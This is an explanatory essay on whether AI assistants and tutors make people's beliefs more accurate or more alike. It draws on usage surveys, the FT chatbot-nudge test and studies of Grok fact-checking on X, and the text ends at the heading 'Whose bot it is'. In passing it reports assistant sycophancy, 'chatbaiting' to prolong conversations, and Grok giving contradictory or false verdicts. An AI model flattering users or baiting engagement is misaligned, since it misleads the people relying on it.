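# Do AI tutors and assistants make people's views more accurate or more alike, and what does that do to disagreement?

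## Accuracy, uniformity and disagreement: what has to be told apart

An AI assistant is a product that answers questions in conversation, such as ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini or Grok. Each of these runs on a large language model, a program that has learned from an enormous amount of text how to continue a piece of writing. An AI tutor is an assistant that a school or company has set up to teach, usually by following a curriculum and adapting to the pupil. A handful of companies make the leading models and train them on much the same text, so a very large number of people now get answers from a few similar sources. Some writers expect this to give the public a common set of facts and fewer things to argue about. Others expect it to make opinion uniform, with a few companies or states deciding what that opinion is. Both groups could be partly right, because predicting that people will know more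 is different from predicting that they will think alike.

### How many people ask, and about what

OpenAI says 1.2 billion people use ChatGPT each week. The figure was 900 million in late February 2026, according to CTV News. The real number is probably somewhat lower, since someone with several accounts or devices can be counted more than once, as Radar Digital noted in *OpenAI questioned over number of ChatGPT users* (2026).

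American surveys give the most detail. *Americans and AI 2026*, a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 US adults (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), found that about half use chatbots (the everyday word for assistants) and about a quarter do so daily. Use is concentrated in ChatGPT, which 44% of adults use, and Gemini, which about a quarter use, while Grok and Claude each reach about one in ten or fewer. Roughly four in ten adults use chatbots to search for information.

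Far fewer people go to a chatbot for news. In August 2026, 15% of US adults got news from one at least sometimes, up from 9% a year earlier, while 65% never did and 1% preferred chatbots to other ways of getting news (Haner, *The Share of Americans Who Get News From AI Chatbots*, 2026). Worldwide, weekly use for news rose from 7% to 10% in a year, and was 17% in the youngest age group and 5% in the oldest (Reuters Institute, *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news*, 2026).

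Estimates of how many people use chatbots for politics depend heavily on the question asked. Van Green (2026), in *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information*, reported that 8% of US adults used chatbots for information on the midterm elections. Of that 8%, 71% (about 6% of all adults) had checked a claim they had heard elsewhere, and 40% (about 3% of all adults) wanted suggestions on how to choose a candidate, according to Fingerlakes1.com's *Pew finds 8% of U.S. adults use AI chatbots for election information* (2026). When the polling firm Verasight asked about politics in general, for *Views on AI in elections* (2026), only 56% of Americans said they never used chatbots to inform themselves, while 24% used them to check facts and 8% to gather information to win an argument. In Britain, Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Conversational AI Increases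 Political Knowledge as Effectively as Self-Directed Internet Search*, estimated that 13% of eligible voters had consulted a chatbot about matters relevant to their vote before the 2024 general election.

Many more people read AI answers they didn't seek out. About 77% of US adults see AI summaries in search results at least sometimes, according to *Americans Increasingly Say They See AI Summaries in Search Results* (Eddy, 2026). People also use search to check political news. In AP-NORC's *State of the Facts 2026* (2026), a poll of 1,036 US adults, 37% said they would turn first to an internet search to check whether a piece of midterm news was true, and 4% said they would turn first to a chatbot. Only 7% had a great deal or quite a bit of trust in information from chatbots about the government, the lowest figure for any source listed. So if AI answers are already changing what the public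 as a whole believes about politics, they are more likely to be doing so through search pages than through deliberate questions to a chatbot.

### More accurate, more alike

Accuracy is how close a person's factual belief is to the best available evidence. It is the part of being "objective" that anyone can measure. Convergence is people's beliefs becoming more alike, whether or not they become more accurate. *Are you there Grok?*, published in the magazine The Argument, argues that a few AI models are restoring a shared reality, and concedes in passing that a shared reality need not be a true one. All four combinations of accuracy or inaccuracy with convergence or its absence occur in ordinary life.

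Guests at a dinner disagree about when the last train leaves. One asks an AI assistant, the answer is right, and everybody accepts it. Their views are now more accurate and more alike.

Everyone in a family believes that swimmers must wait an hour after eating. Two of the children ask, learn that there is little evidence for the rule and drop it, while their parents keep it. The family is now better informed on average but agrees less.

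A museum changes its opening hours. The people on one street have heard different things about the change, and some of them have it right. If they all ask an assistant that gives last year's hours, and they believe it, their views become more alike and less accurate.

Two neighbours dispute a boundary. Each describes the case in his own way to a sycophantic assistant, one that tends to agree with whoever is asking. Each then claims another half metre beyond the surveyor's line, so their views are both less accurate and further apart than before.

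Homogenisation is narrower than convergence. It means a loss of variety in views, arguments or wording because many people draw on the same source. A class may split evenly over school uniforms, as it did last year, while every essay on either side now uses the same few reasons in the same order. The pupils' arguments have become homogeneous even though their opinions have not converged. People can also converge without homogenisation. Surveyors who measure a hill with different instruments and get the same height have not drawn on a common source, so their agreement is good evidence about the hill.

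### Five guesses and one answer

When a question has a numerical answer, an identity from statistics connects accuracy with variety. Suppose that several people estimate a quantity whose true value is θ. Person *i* guesses *x*ᵢ, and the average of all the guesses is *m*. Then:

average of (*x*ᵢ − θ)² = (*m* − θ)² + average of (*x*ᵢ − *m*)²

The left side is the average individual squared error. The right side is the squared error of the group's average plus the variance, which measures the spread of the guesses. The identity follows from writing each person's error as (*x*ᵢ − *m*) + (*m* − θ), squaring it and averaging over everyone. The cross term, 2(*x*ᵢ − *m*)(*m* − θ), averages to zero because deviations from an average sum to zero.

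Suppose a city spends 30% of its budget on schools, and five people guess the percentage as 10, 20, 40, 50 and 60. Their average guess is 36, which is 6 too high, so its squared error is also 36. The variance of the guesses is 344, and the average individual squared error is 380. All five then get an answer of 38 from an assistant, and each moves halfway towards it. The guesses become 24, 29, 39, 44 and 49.

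All five people are now closer to the truth. The person who was 20 too low is now 6 too low, and the one who was 30 too high is now 19 too high. Average individual squared error has dropped to 135. The five also agree more, with the variance of their estimates down to 86. But the group's average has risen to 37, which is slightly less accurate than before, and its squared error has gone from 36 to 49.

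The explanation is that the low guesses had been cancelling part of the error in the high ones. The assistant's answer, 8 away from the truth, is much better than a typical guess in this group and a little worse than the group's average, which was only 6 away. Beating the typical person is enough to improve individuals. To improve the average of a varied crowd an assistant has to beat that average, or else err in the opposite direction, as the table shows for an assistant that says 22. (In each case everybody moves halfway.)

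| | Average individual squared error | Squared error of the group's average | Variance of the guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before anyone asks | 380 | 36 | 344 |
| Assistant says 38 | 135 | 49 | 86 |
| Assistant says 22 | 87 | 1 | 86 |
| Assistant says 90 | 1,175 | 1,089 | 86 |

The last column matters most when reading research on this subject. If everybody moves a fraction *w* of the way towards the same answer, the variance is multiplied by (1 − *w*)², whatever that answer is. An answer of 90, which is far off, brings people together exactly as much as 38, which is fairly close. Greater agreement after using an assistant is therefore not, by itself, evidence that people have learned anything.

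The group's loss in this example is only one percentage point, and it occurs only because these five people happened to err in both directions. Where most people err in the same direction, few of their errors cancel out anyway, so a reasonably good assistant improves both the individual estimates and their average. The group's average also matters only when something depends on it, such as a pooled forecast or a market price. Majority votes are similarly less reliable when voters share their errors. Someone who wants to know the right dose of a medicine has no use for the average of other people's guesses.

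### Disagreement about facts, values and interests

The identity applies only where there is a true value, and much of what people argue about has none. In a town deciding whether to close its high street to cars, residents may disagree about how much traffic would move to the side streets, which is a question of fact. They may agree on the traffic but differ over how much convenience a quiet street is worth, which is a question of values. A shopkeeper may accept every forecast, like quiet streets, and still oppose the plan because she would lose the customers who park outside her door, which is a conflict of interests. An accurate assistant could settle the argument about traffic. It could also help the shopkeeper and the council find a bargain, perhaps a loading bay or a rebate, but no fact it supplied would make their interests the same.

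It is unclear how much political disagreement better facts would remove. When AP-NORC asked Americans whether division in the country comes more from different beliefs about how to address major problems or from reliance on different facts, 54% chose beliefs and 43% chose facts. The poll measures opinions about the causes of division rather than the causes themselves, and its wording blurs the distinction, since a belief about how to address a problem is partly a factual belief about what works. People's accounts of their own thinking are not much more help. On climate change, 77% said that they rely on facts more than on values, and on abortion 49% did. A share as large as 77% must include many people on opposite sides of the climate argument who all believe they are following the facts. An accurate assistant might therefore reduce some of their disagreement, provided that both sides would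 accept its answers.

Disagreement is also different from hostility. Two sisters can vote for opposing parties and have lunch together every Sunday, while supporters of rival football clubs can agree about nearly everything and detest each other. Political scientists distinguish two kinds of polarisation. Ideological polarisation is the distance between groups in what they believe or want. Affective polarisation is dislike and distrust between groups, whatever the distance between their opinions. Researchers often measure affective polarisation by asking people to rate their own party and the other one on a "feeling thermometer" from 0 to 100 and taking the difference. Distrust can also keep facts from doing any good. In the AP-NORC poll, 73% of Democrats thought that Republican campaign messages were rarely or never based on facts, and 66% of Republicans thought the same of Democratic ones.

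Ideological polarisation can grow even as a population becomes more uniform. Suppose three members of one party would set a tax at 10, 20 and 30, and three members of the other would set it at 50, 60 and 70. The members of each party then come to agree with one another, the first party at 19 and the second at 61. The variance across all six people falls from 467 to 441, but the gap between the party averages widens from 40 to 42. This could happen if each party had its own favourite assistant. A researcher who measured only the overall variance would report that people's views had converged.

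### What a study has to measure

To tell these outcomes apart, a study needs a comparison group and a record of people's beliefs before and after they use an assistant. Simply comparing users with non-users would mislead, because the two groups differ to begin with. The Reuters Institute found that 16% of people on the far left and 15% on the far right use chatbots for news each week, against 10% overall, and attributed this to their greater interest in news. From the figures alone, a reader might conclude that chatbots make people extreme.

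Luettgau and colleagues randomly assigned 1,147 UK residents to research political topics with an AI assistant or an ordinary internet search. Participants first rated their agreement with true and false statements on four topics, including immigration and climate change, on a seven-point scale. They then researched two of the topics and rated all the statements again, so the other two topics served as a check for changes unrelated to the research. Belief in true statements rose and belief in false ones fell, by nearly the same amount with either tool. The study therefore measured beliefs before and after the research against a standard of truth. The researchers also recorded political opinions and trust in institutions separately, so they could distinguish learning a fact from changing one's mind about policy.

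The study is less informative about the spread of views. Its measure of extremism counted people whose opinion crossed the midpoint of the scale, so it would miss someone who went from mild to strong agreement, or people on one side whose opinions became more alike. To detect convergence, researchers have to report the variance of answers across people as well as the average. To detect ideological polarisation, they have to report that variance within and between political groups. To measure affective polarisation, they have to ask separate questions about how people feel towards the other side.

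The answer key used to measure accuracy may also be wrong. If researchers take it from the same reference works that the assistant learned from, any error the assistant repeats from those works will be marked correct.

Lasting changes in belief also have to be told apart from immediate ones. Luettgau and colleagues took their second set of ratings straight after the research, on which people using an assistant had spent 18 minutes on average. To learn whether the new beliefs lasted, researchers would have to go back to the same people later, ideally after months of ordinary use. About a quarter of American adults now use an assistant every day, and a single 18-minute session is a poor substitute for that.

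## The argument that assistants give people a common set of facts

No experiment can show in advance what years of asking assistants will do to a whole public, so predictions about it rest partly on reasoning about how companies build and sell these products. In early 2026 several writers reasoned their way to a hopeful answer. They thought that assistants might reverse some of the damage that, in their view, social media had done, by giving people who disagree the same reasonably accurate account of the facts. Pieced together from their essays, the argument runs like this:

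1. A few companies make the models behind most of the assistants that people use.
2. Those models learned from much the same text, in which newspapers, reference works and academic journals carry a lot of weight.
3. In post-training, the later stage of training in which a company shapes how a model answers, the companies steer their models towards mainstream expert opinion.
4. An assistant that knows nothing about the person asking therefore gives everybody roughly the same answer.
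5. The companies have a commercial reason to keep the answers accurate, because customers pay for an assistant that gets things right.
6. An assistant explains expert opinion patiently and without talking down to anyone, so people accept from it what they would resist from an expert.

The writers conclude that people's factual beliefs will move closer together and closer to expert opinion.

Every item on the list is an empirical claim, but the claims need different kinds of evidence. Anyone can check the claims about companies and models by counting the companies and comparing the models' answers. The claim about money is a forecast about a young market. Only studies of people can show whether patience persuades them, and the claims about companies and models could all be true even if no user changed their mind. The judgement that a public is better off when its beliefs follow expert opinion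 is not empirical.

### What each writer predicts

In *Pro-social media*, the journalist Dylan Matthews distinguishes converging media, which give a population a more similar picture of the world, from diverging media, which make those pictures more varied. After a federal immigration agent shot and killed Renee Good in Minneapolis in January 2026 (the essay misprints the year as 2025), people on X asked Grok, the assistant made by Elon Musk's company xAI, whether she had been trying to run the agent over. Grok answered that she had not, and Claude, GPT and Gemini gave similar replies. Matthews expects models with such similar training to agree on basic matters like this, and to keep giving the same answer to people who dislike it. He calls the theory provisional, and his main doubt is that sycophancy could give each user a different assistant.

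The philosopher Dan Williams argues that social media moved influence from experts to ordinary people, and that language models "shift influence back towards expert opinion" (quoted in Roper's *Can AI save the integrity of our news systems?*, 2026). His essay "How AI Will Reshape Public Opinion" appeared on 3 March 2026 and introduced the word "technocratising" to the debate, according to Language Log's *AI ↔ Social Media?* (2026). Williams compares assistants to the "intelligence bureaus" that the journalist Walter Lippmann proposed a century ago to establish facts by scientific methods and explain them to citizens and policymakers. According to *LLMs as new intelligence bureaus*, from the news site Hvylya, he also concedes that Lippmann trusted experts too much, that expert opinion is often biased and wrong, and that assistants might reduce the variety of thinking in society. Another Hvylya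 article reports that he calls his thesis "highly speculative" and names his own heavy use of language models as the main reason he believes it.

The Argument based its case that assistants give people common facts on how the models are produced. Training a leading model takes so much computing equipment that only the largest companies and states can afford it, and the few thousand researchers who do it move between the same firms. Google Patents, Wikipedia, *The New York Times* and the PLOS scientific journals were among the largest sources of training text for two older models, Google's T5 and Meta's Llama. A user can still get an assistant to argue for almost anything, but the essay replies that early printers also produced many conflicting books while a few institutions decided what went to press.

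The economics blogger Noah Smith thinks that training itself will make language models "a force for homogenization and moderation of opinion", and that developers have trouble passing their own politics on to the models. *Will AI Revive the Centre?* (2026), a hostile post on the blog From Arse to Elbow, quotes both claims and objects that a force for moderation is another name for an orthodoxy.

These are four different predictions, and evidence for one is not necessarily evidence for the others. For example, experts could gain influence and still disagree with one another, or a few companies could control the answers and sell a different set to each political party.

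### How similar and how accurate the answers are

Models' answers differ more on what a government should do than on what a video shows. The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* summarises a *Washington Post* investigation in which OpenAI's GPT-5.5 gave only left-leaning arguments in 80% of cases, DeepSeek V4 Pro did so in 70%, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro presented both sides in 93%. So if two people put the same political question to GPT and Gemini, the GPT user would often get a case for the left and the Gemini user a case for each side. The answers are still alike in some ways. When Stephanie Brandl and her colleagues tested popular chatbots on a Danish voting quiz, the models scored at the centre or to the left of it, and all tended to favour certain parties, according to the University of Copenhagen's *Researchers* (2026).

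Such tests also measure assistants when their answers are most uniform, at the start of a conversation, before they have any information about the user. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?*, which used political quizzes of this sort, cautions that they cannot fully capture how a chatbot behaves over a long conversation, one of the most common uses.

The evidence on accuracy conflicts. *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (Huo, 2026) describes a test by the American broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources. They asked chatbots about false stories that China, Iran and Russia had spread. The chatbots mostly debunked the stories, and were less likely than search engines to pass them on uncritically. A few months earlier, researchers had asked ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok more than 3,100 questions about the news. Nearly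 36% of the answers about elections, and nearly 52% of Grok's, contained at least one factual error, according to The Star's *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026).

The difficulty of the questions may explain much of the difference. When a false story is circulating, someone has often published a rebuttal that an assistant can find and repeat. Details of a current election change from week to week, and a long answer gives a model many chances to get one wrong. If this is right, assistants are better at refuting well-known falsehoods than at reporting current news reliably, and they would have to do both well to give people a common set of facts.

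### Whether accuracy pays

Social media companies sell attention, while AI companies sell something closer to expert help. Williams argues that a company trying to profit from giving everyone expert-level intelligence has little reason to produce partisan or misleading material, and risks its reputation and lawsuits if it does. Kotran (2026), in *Is AI a moderating our information landscape?*, adds that the most important customers are businesses. Lawyers and bankers need a model that gets facts right, and the public benefits from a product built to their standard.

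The political commentator Richard Hanania (2026) thinks that partisan assistants will sell badly for the same reason that other partisan products do. He argues that people mostly buy what works and that nobody sets out to be brainwashed. His example is the $500 "Freedom Phone" that conservative influencers promoted in 2021, which was a rebranded Chinese handset that normally cost $119. The example doesn't fully support his argument, because a buyer can tell whether a phone drops calls, but a reader may not notice that an answer about immigration is slanted. Companies lose customers over errors that customers can detect, such as faulty code or a misquoted contract. On contested political questions, answers that keep customers comfortable may sell better.

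The way these companies earn money could also change. MediaCat's *Will AI calm us all down a bit?* points to "chatbaiting", the use of teasing replies to prolong a conversation, as a sign that AI firms may chase engagement as social networks did. Commenters on Smith's newsletter, Noahpinion, expected companies to work advertising into their assistants' answers, and one thought paying users would be safer from this than free users.

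The claim about patience is more plausible, at least as psychology. Experts who correct members of the public can seem condescending, and sometimes are. Williams argues, according to Hvylya's *Anti-social media*, that people can question an assistant for as long as they like without tiring it or losing face. Hanania adds that a committed conspiracy theorist often knows more details about his subject than anyone who argues with him, so a human opponent would need days of preparation to answer points that an assistant can address at once. Both writers cite experiments in which conversations with a language model weakened belief in conspiracy theories. However, the participants had agreed to have those conversations. At home, people have to want to ask, and Kotran limits his claim to people who turn to a chatbot instead of scrolling through a feed.

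### Printing, radio and television

All these writers draw on the history of earlier media, and the printing press complicates their case. Matthews treats it as the classic diverging technology. It let Protestants spread their ideas more widely than earlier heretics could and, as the historian Elizabeth Eisenstein argued, let scholars compare texts and find contradictions between them. The Argument uses the press to illustrate both divergence and convergence. Western Europe produced 2.7 million books in the 1300s, and printers produced 12.5 million between 1454 and 1500. Print carried Luther's pamphlets, but it also spread a London standard of English at the expense of other varieties and gave states the paper they needed for uniform laws and tax records.

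In *Social media is populist and polarising; AI may be the opposite* (*Financial Times*, 28 March 2026), John Burn-Murdoch grouped the printing press with TikTok, as media that let more people publish, and radio with television. From Arse to Elbow disputes both groupings. An early press was an expensive machine that needed a team of craftsmen, and in England the Stationers' Company soon held a monopoly over printing. Cheap popular booklets did not appear in large numbers until about a century later. Amateurs were broadcasting by radio from the 1920s.

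A commenter on Language Log compared radio in America and Britain. American radio served minority tastes better than television did, because a local station could afford to make its own programmes. In Britain, only the BBC could legally run a station until the 1970s. The two countries had the same technology, but their different laws led to a different range of voices. This counts against any claim that a medium by its nature makes people's views more or less alike. Whether assistants make views more alike will depend on things that could change, such as how many companies survive, what governments demand of them and how far each assistant adapts to its user.

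American network television is the closest and least comfortable parallel. In the mid-1960s, 90% of the televisions in use at dinner time showed one of three newscasts, according to figures Matthews takes from Charles Ponce de Leon's history of TV news. With so few competitors, none had much to gain by being different. All three relied heavily on politicians, diplomats and other official sources, so viewers could easily assume that everyone important held similar views. Matthews calls the result a limited and slanted consensus. In 1961 the head of CBS, William Paley, fired the correspondent Howard K. Smith for "editorializing" in favour of the Freedom Riders, who were challenging racial segregation on buses in the South. Vox's *AI could reverse social media's worst consequence* (2026) likewise credits the networks with broad agreement on basic facts, but blames them for helping the government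 wage a war based on lies.

Assistants may have a similar slant. ScholarPeer's *Chatbots Lean Toward the Status Quo* (2026) reports that six chatbots backed an existing policy about 70% of the time, but backed the same trade-off only about 34% of the time when the question presented it as new. Their advice on recipes and home heating showed no clear bias of this sort. People who absorbed such answers would agree more, and they would agree on whatever policies were already in force. A test that sorts answers into left and right could easily miss this bias.

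Unlike assistants, the evening news on television gave viewers the same stories, in the same order, without their asking. An assistant answers the questions it gets, and few people ask one for the news, so millions of people can use the same model without ever hearing about the same events.

It is also doubtful that social media has done much damage for assistants to reverse. From Arse to Elbow notes that the American parties began to move apart in the 1970s, long before social media. In Britain, people who get most of their political news from social media trust Parliament and the courts less and are more likely to vote for Reform or the Greens, but NatCen's *New research shows limited evidence that social media polarises public opinion* (2025) judges the wider fear of polarisation exaggerated. Assistants could still bring people's beliefs together even if social media had never driven them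 apart, but it would be a mistake to assume that this effect would be as large as the harm done by social media.

### The *Financial Times* test

Burn-Murdoch tried to use measurement rather than analogy. He started with tens of thousands of answers to questions about policy and society from the Cooperative Election Study, a survey of Americans. According to Hvylya's *Grok nudges right, GPT nudges left*, each chatbot then discussed each of 61 topics several times with simulated users, which were themselves language models. Half of these users had no political background, and the other half had personas based on the beliefs of real Americans. YouGov polling on which partisans prefer which chatbot determined which users talked to which chatbot.

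The next step was to turn a conversation into a "nudge". According to James Rosen-Birch, an organisational scientist writing in UnHerd (2026), Burn-Murdoch took a weighted average, with 80% of the weight on the simulated user's opening position and 20% on the chatbot's response. If *u* is the user's position and *c* the chatbot's, then:

new position = 0.8*u* + 0.2*c*, so nudge = 0.2(*c* − *u*)

If a chatbot sits at −2 on a scale from −10 (far left) to 10 (far right), and each user moves a fifth of the way towards it, a user at −9 moves to −7.6, one at 0 to −0.4, and one at 8 to 6. This matches what Burn-Murdoch reported for GPT, Gemini and DeepSeek, which moved most people slightly to the left and the far left towards the centre. Grok, which sits on the centre-right, moved most people to the right and conservative hardliners towards the centre. Conspiracy claims, such as a link between vaccines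 and autism, are over-represented among people who post on social media, but the chatbots almost never endorsed them.

Much of the moderation follows from the formula. As in the school-budget example, giving everyone the same answer narrows the spread of opinion, and with these weights the variance falls to 64% of its original value (0.8 squared). Only the chatbot's position and how far it shifts to suit the user come from the data. A chatbot that moved halfway toward each user's view would reduce the variance to 81%, and one that agreed completely with every user would leave it unchanged. The informative finding is therefore that chatbots that knew a user's politics still took, on average, a less extreme position than hardliners on either side.

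That finding also answers Rosen-Birch's objection that Burn-Murdoch had ignored sycophancy. According to the article, the results hold after allowing for it. But simulated users may not fully reproduce the pressure that a real person puts on an assistant over weeks.

His other objections are stronger. Burn-Murdoch justified the 20% weight by citing a study in the journal *Science* in which people talked to models instructed to change their minds. A simple instruction to persuade moved opinions by about 8.3 percentage points, and an instruction to use plenty of facts moved them by almost 11, according to Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*. Those shifts would be a fifth of the distance if people had started about 40 to 55 points from the model's position, so the figure isn't absurd for a model that is trying to persuade. An assistant that is only answering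 a question may well have less effect, and nothing suggests that it moves a hardliner and a waverer by the same fraction. The political communication researcher Felix Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, warns that even real persuasive ability may be hard to turn into influence outside a test. Rosen-Birch also points out that nobody has shown that one language model's response to another is a fair stand-in for a person's.

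From Arse to Elbow disputes the scale. After an argument with Burn-Murdoch on Bluesky, it concluded that the survey items had been chosen to separate Democrats from Republicans, so that the "far left" position was roughly Barack Obama's. This is one side's account of the exchange, but if it is right, some of what the article counts as a retreat from extremism was a move away from ordinary Democratic opinion. Where a policy question depends on values, moving towards the centre does not make a view more accurate, whereas rejecting the conspiracy claims does, because they are false.

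What Burn-Murdoch measured, then, was what chatbots tell simulated users. No real person's belief entered the calculation after the original survey.

### Disagreements that facts do not settle

Even if everybody believed an accurate assistant, conflicts of values and interests, like the one over the high street, would remain. People seldom work out their political opinions alone from evidence. They form them in families, congregations, unions and parties. These groups also give members a reason to compromise, because they expect to deal with one another again. The philosopher John Dewey called people a "public" when they recognise a shared problem and act together to solve it. Such a public needs members who will stay after losing an argument, and better information alone does not create that loyalty.

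David Robinson's book *Voices in the Code* (2022) follows one such dispute, over the formula that allocates kidneys to transplant patients across the United States. Doctors and scientists dominated the debate at first but later had to share it with patients and donors' families. The groups took a decade to reach a compromise that most could accept. An assistant could have given everyone the same survival statistics at the start, but no statistic determines how to weigh the extra years a young patient would gain against the claim of an older one who has waited longer.

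The Minnesota coalition ISAIAH brings together mosques, churches, rural groups, childcare centres and Black barbershops. When the Supreme Court overturned the constitutional right to abortion in 2022, many of the coalition's progressive Christians were furious, while the Muslim members, the barbershops and part of the rural base supported the decision. They disagreed even though they all knew what the court had decided. ISAIAH survived because its leaders had spent years meeting and bargaining with one another, and in 2023 it helped pass a large package of social legislation through a state senate with a one-vote majority.

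Williams accepts that disagreements of this kind limit how much political conflict an accurate assistant could remove. He writes that bringing immigration policy closer to what voters want would very likely reduce right-wing populism more than any change in the information they receive. He claims an effect for assistants only "at the margin".

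## Grok as a referee in public arguments on X

The *Financial Times* test used simulated users, but on X, real people ask an assistant about factual disputes in front of the people they are arguing with. Someone who doubts a post might reply "@grok is this true?", and Grok's account posts an answer underneath. *Fact-check?* (Wack and Warren, 2026) reports a median wait of 59 seconds. A conversation with ChatGPT is private, but anyone reading the thread can see Grok's answer, including the author of the post and the person who doubted it. This is the closest thing in everyday use to the shared reference point that Matthews and Williams hope for.

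### Who asks, and about whom

X added Grok to its threads in March 2025. Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2026), in *@Grok Is This True?*, collected the English-language fact-checking requests that people sent to Grok or to a bot from the AI search company Perplexity between February and September 2025. They counted 1,671,841 such requests, or 7.6% of all interactions with the two bots. Most were about politics, economics and current events.

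People who asked Grok were much more likely to be Republicans than Democrats, and the reverse was true for Perplexity. Supporters of both parties asked more often about posts by Republicans. Both bots rated posts from Republican-leaning accounts as inaccurate more often, as professional fact-checkers and crowds of ordinary people had done in earlier research. These ratings cover only posts that somebody chose to question, so they are a poor guide to the accuracy of each side's posts overall.

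Many people who tag Grok already know what answer they want, and users recruit it as an ally more often than they ask it to referee. In *Grok in the Wild*, Mei, Wolfe and colleagues used a language model to sort 41,735 exchanges from late 2025 by Grok's role. Grok was simply a source of information in 34.6% of them. It was an "advocate", brought in to support one side, in 19.4%, and a "truth arbiter", deciding a disputed claim, in 11.2%. In another 12.2% it was an "adversary" arguing against the user. One person asked Grok to explain the saying "birds of a feather flock together", then asked how it applied to the people in Jeffrey Epstein's birthday book. The researchers saw little sycophancy, however, and Grok often kept to its position when users objected.

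The posts that people doubt are often accurate. In a 10% sample of requests to Grok from January and February 2026, Wack and Warren found 19,042 posts on which it had given a clear verdict, and it rated 51.4% of them true. About a quarter of the requests looked rhetorical, but excluding them raised the figure only to 53.2%. These verdicts are Grok's own, so they don't prove that half the doubt was misplaced. If they are roughly right, though, an assistant can make people's beliefs more accurate by confirming true claims as well as by refuting false ones. Professional fact-checkers seldom confirm claims; across 39 organisations, only 8% of verdicts were "true".

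### Few people see the same answer

Most Grok replies reach few people. Half of the replies that Mei and colleagues followed had 20 views or fewer after 48 hours, while the posts that opened those conversations had a median of 39,304. One reason is that users tagged Grok a median of 7.8 hours after the opening post, when most readers had probably moved on. *Asking Grok* (Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs, 2026) also found a low median, 44 views, in a sample of 169,137 exchanges from spring 2025.

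In that sample, 76.8% of users asked Grok only once, which Bobek and colleagues took as a sign that use was widespread but shallow. The real share of one-time users must be lower, because the researchers sampled exchanges at random, and someone who tagged Grok ten times that spring could easily appear only once.

Grok's total audience is still large. During the study by Mei and colleagues, Grok posted about 8,500 replies an hour in English. The replies averaged 147 views, far above the median, because a few were very popular. That comes to roughly 30 million views a day. Many people on X therefore read something Grok has written, but they mostly read different replies.

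Grok may give different answers even to people in the same thread. In *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war*, the Digital Forensic Research Lab, which studies disinformation, examined about 130,000 of Grok's posts on the war between Israel and Iran in June 2025. One example was an AI-generated video of a wrecked airport that reached 6.8 million views. Users tagged Grok under it 353 times and got 312 replies. Some replies confirmed the destruction and others denied it, sometimes within the same minute, so people on either side could quote Grok in support. Grok placed the airport in Beirut, Gaza and Tehran in different replies, and said the video showed the words "Gaza" and "Beirut Airport", when its only text was "Tel Aviv" in Arabic.

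### How often Grok is right

Before a correction appeared under the airport video, 31% of Grok's replies confirmed that the video showed damage at Tel Aviv's airport. DFRLab chose viral cases from the first days of a war, so this figure doesn't measure Grok's usual error rate. *Who gets Grokked the most?* (Mantzarlis, 2026) lists similar mistakes in other breaking news, including American strikes on Iran, Alex Pretti's killing and the attack at Bondi Beach. But Grok consistently declined to confirm a false rumour that an Iranian general was an Israeli agent and safe in Israel, according to DFRLab's check of more than 170 replies.

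In a broader test, Renault and colleagues compared the bots with professional fact-checkers on 100 posts that users had questioned. Grok's ratings agreed with the fact-checkers' 54.5% of the time, and Perplexity's 57.7%. The fact-checkers agreed with one another only 64.0% of the time, so a bot as good as a fact-checker would agree with them about that often. Grok fell short of that rate by nine or ten percentage points and Perplexity by about six. The fact-checkers' low agreement suggests that many of the posts had no clear verdict, perhaps because they were partly true or left something out.

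According to Wack and Warren, the gap almost disappears in a September 2026 revision of the paper. On 188 posts, Grok-3 agreed with a fact-checker 57.9% of the time, while the fact-checkers agreed with each other 59.3% of the time. More of the change came from lower agreement among the fact-checkers than from improvement by Grok.

The first version of the paper also tested models through xAI's programming interface instead of through X. These models agreed with fact-checkers more often than the bot on X did, and the difference between them and the professionals was not statistically significant. Timing may explain some of this, since a model queried months later can find reports that did not exist when the first user asked.

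Grok-3 dates from early 2025, and there is only indirect evidence about the versions that replaced it. Wack and Warren gave a Perplexity model 600 requests from early 2026. Where it could reach a conclusion, it agreed with 84.2% of Grok's "true" verdicts and 79.8% of its "false" ones. In the 2025 data, Renault and colleagues found that Grok and Perplexity agreed on only 52.6% of the posts that both rated. But the older figure includes many posts that at least one bot rated somewhere between true and false, and the newer test left most such cases out, so the higher agreement is not good evidence that Grok has improved.

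Two bots can also give the same wrong answer. During the 2025 war, a false story spread that flight-tracking data showed Chinese cargo planes carrying military aid to Iran. According to NewsGuard, the Grok and Perplexity accounts on X both confirmed it, and six of 11 leading chatbots repeated it as fact. Perplexity's post cited "multiple credible reports". This looks like correlated error, in which many people or systems make the same mistake because they share a source. Someone who checked Grok's verdict with Perplexity would have become more confident in a false story.

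Grok tends to be more accurate once people have checked a claim. It began citing a correction by X's volunteers a minute after the correction appeared under the airport video, and used it 67 times as evidence that the video was fake, though Grok still occasionally called the footage real. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, asked several chatbots about false stories before and after publishing its own articles on those stories. Grok and one Gemini model used Full Fact's work to give correct answers about AI-generated pictures of the Earth, while two other Gemini models kept giving wrong answers.

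*Fact-Checking in the Age of AI* (ASL19, 2026) gives a larger example, from the war that began in February 2026. It counts how often Grok cited Factnameh, ASL19's Persian-language fact-checking service. Grok cited it three times on the day before the first attacks, 147 times on the day itself and 214 times the next day. By the ceasefire in April there had been 560 citations, in 17 languages. Many were in replies about a missile strike on a girls' school in Minab, after posts claimed that the footage came from Afghanistan or Pakistan. Factnameh had traced key footage to the school. The count covers only replies that mention Factnameh, so it leaves out cases where Grok had no reliable source to use, and ASL19 acknowledges that Grok sometimes failed to spot manipulated material. But the count does show that Grok brought a small Persian-language team's fact-checking to people who would never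 have visited its website.

Most readers would struggle to trace an answer back to work like this. Only 30.4% of the replies in Wack and Warren's sample named a source or gave a link. Another 59.8% referred vaguely to reports or searches, and the rest gave no evidence. Alex Mahadevan of the Poynter Institute, a journalism school, has spent years teaching people to leave a doubtful post and look for reliable sources elsewhere. He said in Al Jazeera's *As millions adopt Grok to fact-check, misinformation abounds* that he sees the opposite happening with Grok.

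### Whose bot it is

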